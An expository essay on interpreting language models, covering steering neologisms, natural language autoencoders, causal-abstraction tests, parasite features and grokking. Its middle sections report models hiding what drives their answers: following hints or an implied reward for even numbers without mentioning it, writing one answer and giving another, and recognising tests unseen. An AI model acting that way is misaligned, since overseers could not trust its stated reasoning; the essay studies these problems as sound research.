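In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of the four moves beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before that lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

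All four grandmasters improved, but by only one to five puzzles each. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it, so the scores may understate what they learned.

Hewitt and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people can learn alien concepts, and it partly supports that premise. It gives less support to their proposal, because the grandmasters learned from examples and nobody named the concepts. The grandmasters were also some of the best players in the world. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can learn a concept only if it is just beyond what they already know, and most of what a language model does may be too far beyond what anyone knows.

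### Whether new words are necessary

Hewitt and colleagues think the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen once machines exceed human ability, because we can't yet have the concepts behind skills that nobody has. They are replying to people who expect the problem to solve itself as larger models come to share our concepts. They add that small, meaningless changes to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's response, for reasons nobody can follow. Their reply seems fair, but Schut and colleagues point out that superhuman skill can also come from computing power alone. A program that only calculates further ahead than a person may contain no new concept for us to learn.

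Some evidence suggests that models don't simply absorb our vocabulary either. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites Zheng and others, who found that replacing one word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation quality on average.

Others think existing words are enough, since we can always describe a new concept in more words. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions slow communication. Someone who had to explain what a house is each time could hardly talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but the experiments don't yet show that anyone needs them. English descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap, while the neologisms closed 92 per cent. The worst description, for frequent use of "like", failed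 even though a person can state that property in five words.

In a harder case, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for replies to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Nobody knows how to say in English what makes a reply probable in this sense. With the new word in the prompt, 67 per cent of Gemma's replies met this criterion, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers also trained words for short replies and for replies with more numbers, and tested all three together. The combined score was 48 per cent with the new words and 39 per cent with examples. For short replies alone, examples did better, scoring 92 per cent compared with 74 per cent for the new word.

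A third group would rather have a complete map of a model's circuits than any vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues answer that such maps don't scale to large models, and that researchers haven't been able to explain even a roundworm from its complete wiring diagram. They also ask where the detail should stop, since one could continue from circuits to chips to atoms. These are reasons not to rely on a map alone, but a circuit at least describes how a model produces its output, while a neologism only connects a prompt to a kind of reply.

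### A word that works but nobody understands

Hewitt and colleagues count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate usefully, for example to get a model to do what they want. By that standard "lack" is a success, but nobody who knows English would have guessed what it does, and learning that it shortens replies doesn't explain why. Similarly, a user can use the new word for replies to which Gemini assigns high probability without having any idea what such a reply will be like.

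People can therefore steer a model with a word they don't understand. The grandmasters' test came closer to testing understanding, because they had to apply each concept to positions they hadn't seen. In a comparable test for a neologism, people would see some examples of its use and then pick out which of several new replies the word had produced. If they could do this for the Gemini word, they would have learned a machine concept, and the concept would be worth naming. The experiments so far measured only whether the word changed the model's replies.

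Communication also goes only one way for now, because Gemma can read its neologisms but Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues don't let it write them.

### What models write about their own reasoning

Models already write a lot of ordinary English about what they are doing. Explanations they give afterwards can be wrong, as when Claude says that it carries the 1 when it adds. The notes that many models write before they answer should be better evidence, because the model can use them when it answers. Gemini's notes were better evidence in the case of the shutdown script. If a problem is too hard to solve without notes, the intermediate results have to appear somewhere in them.

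But a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic put hints into questions and found that reasoning models often followed a hint without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe further cases at Anthropic. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without those instructions it always gave an odd one. The result depended on small details of the prompt, and they apparently couldn't reproduce it through the public service. In another case, an early version of the model repeatedly worked out in writing that an answer was 24 and then gave it as 48, so someone who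 had only the written working would have predicted the model's answer incorrectly.

### Turning activations into text and back

To get at what models leave out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the activations for one token at one layer and writes a few short passages describing them. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to recover the activations. If h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction, training tries to make |h − ĥ|² small on average. The researchers measure success by

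1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²)/(average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average list. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs the text became gibberish, but the reconstructor could still recover the activations from it. The researchers therefore first train both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text the model was reading, which raises the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for passages that lead to good reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

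A good score could still come from a private code hidden in the wording. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

Many of the individual claims are false, however. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Such errors were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. But they could check only claims about the input text, and people most want to check claims about what the model is doing with that text.

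They tested those indirectly. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time.

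Their most useful result involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, as though the user were not really an English speaker. So the team looked for training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and found some. Nobody has yet found a comparable cause for DeepSeek's Russian reply about the lifeboat.

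The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that the model had recognised a test. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it in its own writing. In ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions mentioned being tested in 4 per cent of transcripts. But on a test about blackmail, the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even descriptions of tokens next to the model's own remarks about being tested did not mention it.

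### Identifying an activation or explaining it

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think this claim is too strong. The reconstructor needs only enough information to tell one activation from another, and a description can provide that while being wrong about what the activation does.

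*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related method by Chalnev. Its descriptions identified the right activation from among 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high figure as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

The verbalizer might also just be rewriting nearby text. Researchers can test this with models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word in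 most cases. These results suggest that the verbalizer does more than rewrite nearby text, although it could sometimes guess the word from the hints.

Bazzani and Mossing provide better evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the descriptions add information. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of an old book. The model was more accurate reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself, with almost every phrasing of the question. Its activations evidently held information that it couldn't report when asked.

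But they also found that longer training made some descriptions less useful. Every measure improved over the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept getting closer. We would expect this from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by also rewarding true statements near the end of training, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

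NLAs have so far done worst at the task closest to the purpose of an analytical model. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improved design helped much. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, predicted whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour no better than the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, in which case even a perfect translation of them would reveal little about it.

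## How can an explanation of a model be shown to be wrong?

Researchers can test an explanation by checking whether it correctly predicts the model's answers to new inputs, and whether the model responds as the explanation predicts when they change its activations. They can also check whether the same method would produce an explanation for a network that has learned nothing, and whether other explanations fit just as well. Claude's claim that it carries the 1 when it adds looked false only after researchers traced the computation, and three research groups have given three different descriptions of how models add.

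### Predicting answers to changed inputs

Suppose a model answers that vegans can't eat honey, and explains that vegans eat nothing that comes from animals. A reader would then expect it to answer that vegans can't eat yoghurt either. If it answers that they can, the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction about the model, even though it is true of vegans.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines counterfactual simulatability as how well people can infer a model's answers to changed inputs from its explanation of one answer. Precision measures how often their inferences match the model's actual answers, counting only the questions for which the explanation lets them infer an answer. If a reader can infer answers to ten changed questions and eight match the model's, precision is 80 per cent. Generality measures how widely the explanation applies, which matters because an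 explanation that covered very few questions could be perfectly precise and almost useless.

Readers might also guess correctly without the explanation, since most people know what vegans eat. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore asks people and language models to predict the answers before and after they see the explanation, and counts only the improvement. Karvonen and others made a similar comparison when they tested descriptions of a model's activations against the transcript alone, and the descriptions failed.

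A false explanation can still lead to correct predictions. Someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying the 1 would predict its answers to short sums very well, because carrying gives the right answers and Claude usually does too. Changing the inputs can distinguish two explanations only if they imply different answers. When they don't, researchers have to alter the computation inside the model.

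### Swapping part of a computation

Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third to the result. For 2 + 3 + 4, the intermediate sum should be 5 and the answer 9. For 6 + 1 + 5, they should be 7 and 12. Researchers can run the network on both, copy the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the claim is right, the network should now add 7 and 4:

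| Answer after the swap | What it suggests about the copied activations |
|---|---|
| 11 | They hold the sum of the first two numbers, as claimed |
| 9 | The network doesn't use them |
| 12 | They hold the final answer |
| 8 | They hold the sum of the last two numbers |

This swap is called an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm would give.

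Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the same idea to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a translation between them for which

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

Here τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change in the activations into a change in those variables. In the example, ω turns the copying step into "set the intermediate sum to 7". The equation has to hold for every permitted change, so the algorithm must match the network's behavior under those changes as well as its ordinary behavior.

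Finding the translation can be difficult. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that classified whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, as two identical triangles and two identical circles do. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find those results in separate groups of neurons, but they did find them after rotating the activations, which means reading along arrows that each involve several neurons, as in the example of French and legal text. Geiger and colleagues therefore define whether a network carries out an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, and someone has to choose that class.

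### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be as complicated as anyone likes, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task, under conditions they consider reasonable for real networks. The most important conditions are that each layer's activations still identify the input exactly, and that in every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

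Under these conditions the translation can act as an enormous lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations and assign whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can supply activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm fits because the translation itself carries out the algorithm's steps.

Sutter and colleagues found that such translations can be learned in practice. In one example of their task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded the name that appeared twice. When they used a flexible neural network as the translation, the swaps worked 100 per cent of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

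Researchers usually reply by restricting the translation, most often to rotations. This restores some content to the explanation, because an algorithm can now fail to fit. In the same experiment, rotations reached near-perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

But the conclusion then depends on the assumption that networks store information along straight directions. Researchers have trained small recurrent networks that don't, though in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that was stored any other way. A researcher who allows only rotations may therefore miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which other transformations to allow, and allowing all of them lets a researcher find any mechanism.

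Testing an explanation on new material can help show that it is wrong. The flexible translation failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared during fitting, as a lookup table would. Researchers should therefore hold back whole categories of input from fitting, such as a set of names, and not just individual sentences.

### A carry that the model doesn't use

Simple translations can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. If the model uses the school method, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a carry using rotations. *Parasite Features* used a slightly more flexible translation, still linear, and the swaps worked well.

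The translation only appeared to identify the carry, because it had combined two separate directions in the activations, u and v. Position along u shows whether a sum needs a carry, but moving along u doesn't affect the answer. Moving far enough along v changes the answer by ten, but ordinary sums all lie in the middle, where moving along v has no such effect.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let u be 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without, and let v be 0 for both. Suppose the translation describes each sum by u and by w = v − u. For 27 + 64, u is 1 and w is −1. If researchers copy in u = −1 from 18 + 11 and hold w fixed, then

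v = w + u = −1 − 1 = −2

and a v of −2 lowers the answer by ten. Yet v was 0 in both of the original runs. In normal use the model never moves v in response to u, so the connection between them exists only in the translation. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

They exposed it partly by removing both directions from the activations. The model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This is strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of the network could have compensated. They also used the method to look for an absurd feature. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, they found a supposed feature that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman, as in "the woman are". No competent model of English follows that rule, so a method that finds it is too permissive.

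The team proved that parasite features can arise even when the translation is restricted to rotations, although under stricter conditions. Successful swapping is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of explanation. Checking whether swapping also succeeds for a rule that the model can't be following seems an easy way to judge how strong the evidence from a success is.

### Explanations of untrained networks

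In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 10,000 tests with no real effect to find should produce about 500 positive results by chance.

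*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI research. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and comparing the scores. If k of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

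p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

is the usual statistical measure of how easily chance could have produced the result. With 100 copies, p is about 1 per cent if none of them matches the trained network, and about 31 per cent if 30 do.

One test trained probes on each layer of BERT, an early Google language model, to detect whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer, but not significantly better on any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. A network with random weights still passes on information about the words it receives, and a probe can itself learn that "dreadful" goes with bad reviews. The probes' accuracy therefore didn't show that BERT had computed the sentiment.

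A probe for the locations of places gave a more encouraging result. In the small model Pythia-160m, the embeddings of place names accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude before any layer had processed them. Passing these embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers added geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

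*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls random networks a low bar, and its larger proposal is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. In this view an explanation e is a simpler model fitted to answer a chosen set of questions about the network, and its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. This resembles scoring a rule about behaviour by the information it provides, except that the questions can also be about interventions. Researchers would have to state which questions they chose, which kinds of explanation they allowed and how they measured error. They would then report all the explanations that fit about equally well, much as a pollster reports a margin of error.

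Under this scheme, researchers could still choose questions that favour their own explanation, though readers could at least see that they had. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce ideas rather than test them. Even for engineers who only care whether an explanation is useful, a benchmark of usefulness needs a comparison with random networks too. Without one, it can give a high score to an explanation that reflects nothing the network has learned.

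### Counting the explanations that fit

Identifiability means that the evidence singles out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested for it on a network so small that the researchers could list the possible explanations. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

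The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to match the activations of each neuron in a circuit to a logical step, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all circuits. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that passed every swap. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

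As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one. Networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four functions, probably because they had less spare capacity. Language models do far more than four things, so the problem of multiple interpretations might be less severe in them than in the toy networks, but nobody has shown that it is.

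Some of the ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input X, either 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one containing only B. Since A and B are interchangeable, no preference for simplicity can choose between them. Forcing a neuron to 1 when X is 0 gives more information:

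| | Normal output | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Either is enough" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two interventions rule out both of the simpler accounts. Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit exactly. In a large network, though, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

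### Different questions about grokking

Explanations that seem to compete may answer different questions. A good example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training data, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly does well on them. The network usually becomes simpler inside when this happens, as if a general rule had replaced a long list of cases.

Researchers have explained grokking in many ways. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites papers that variously attribute it to a change in how training proceeds, training's preference for solutions with wide margins between right and wrong answers, or competition between parts of the network. *ExPLAIND* (2025) describes an explanation by Neel Nanda and others in which the network memorises, then forms a circuit for the general rule, then removes what it memorised.

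*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, offers a way to sort such accounts. It classifies explanations by the level of organisation they describe, the kind of analysis they use, the period they cover and how widely they are meant to apply. Applied to grokking, its distinctions suggest that some of these accounts are compatible:

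| Account | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|
| Memorising, forming a circuit, clearing up | What changes inside the network, and in what order? |
| A change in how training proceeds | Why does the improvement come so late? |
| A preference for wide margins | Why does training end with a solution that works on new examples? |

Someone could accept all three, because showing that training favours wide margins wouldn't refute the claim that a circuit forms before the memorised examples disappear. But *ExPLAIND* proposes a different sequence, in which the network memorises, then forms a chain of representations, then adjusts its input and output ends to each other. This competes with Nanda's account if both are meant to describe the same stretch of training in the same kind of network, and researchers could check saved copies of the network to see which sequence fits.

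Grokking may matter for language models too. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study that reports it in large-scale pretraining, where performance on different subjects improved at different times, often well after the training loss had levelled off. The paper argues that if grokking follows a similar course across subjects, it may be a general law of networks and training, and that a mechanistic explanation is then not a satisfactory goal. This conclusion seems hasty. Even if a law could predict when a model will improve at chemistry, a developer would still need the mechanism to know what the model had learned.

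### When one explanation is enough

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers treating explanations of networks the same way and accepting any that people can use to predict or control the network.

This is reasonable for predicting ordinary behaviour. Any of the 45,543 interpretations gives the right output for XOR, so someone who only wants the output doesn't need to choose between them. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is no new input on which the interpretations could differ. Two accounts of a language model may give the same predictions for every prompt researchers have tried and different predictions for the next, so anyone who relies on one account for unfamiliar prompts should find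 out where the other differs.

Steering a model is similar. A developer who wants the two-neuron network to output 1 can set either A or B to 1, and either of the simpler accounts would be enough to show how.

Removing a behaviour is harder. If the developer believes that only A matters and switches it off, the network will behave exactly as before, because B is still working. Someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model, or to establish that it has no hidden aim, has the same problem. They need to know every route by which the model could produce the behaviour, and finding one circuit that works doesn't show that there are no others. They don't necessarily need a unique explanation, since a developer who knew that either neuron was enough would know to switch off both.
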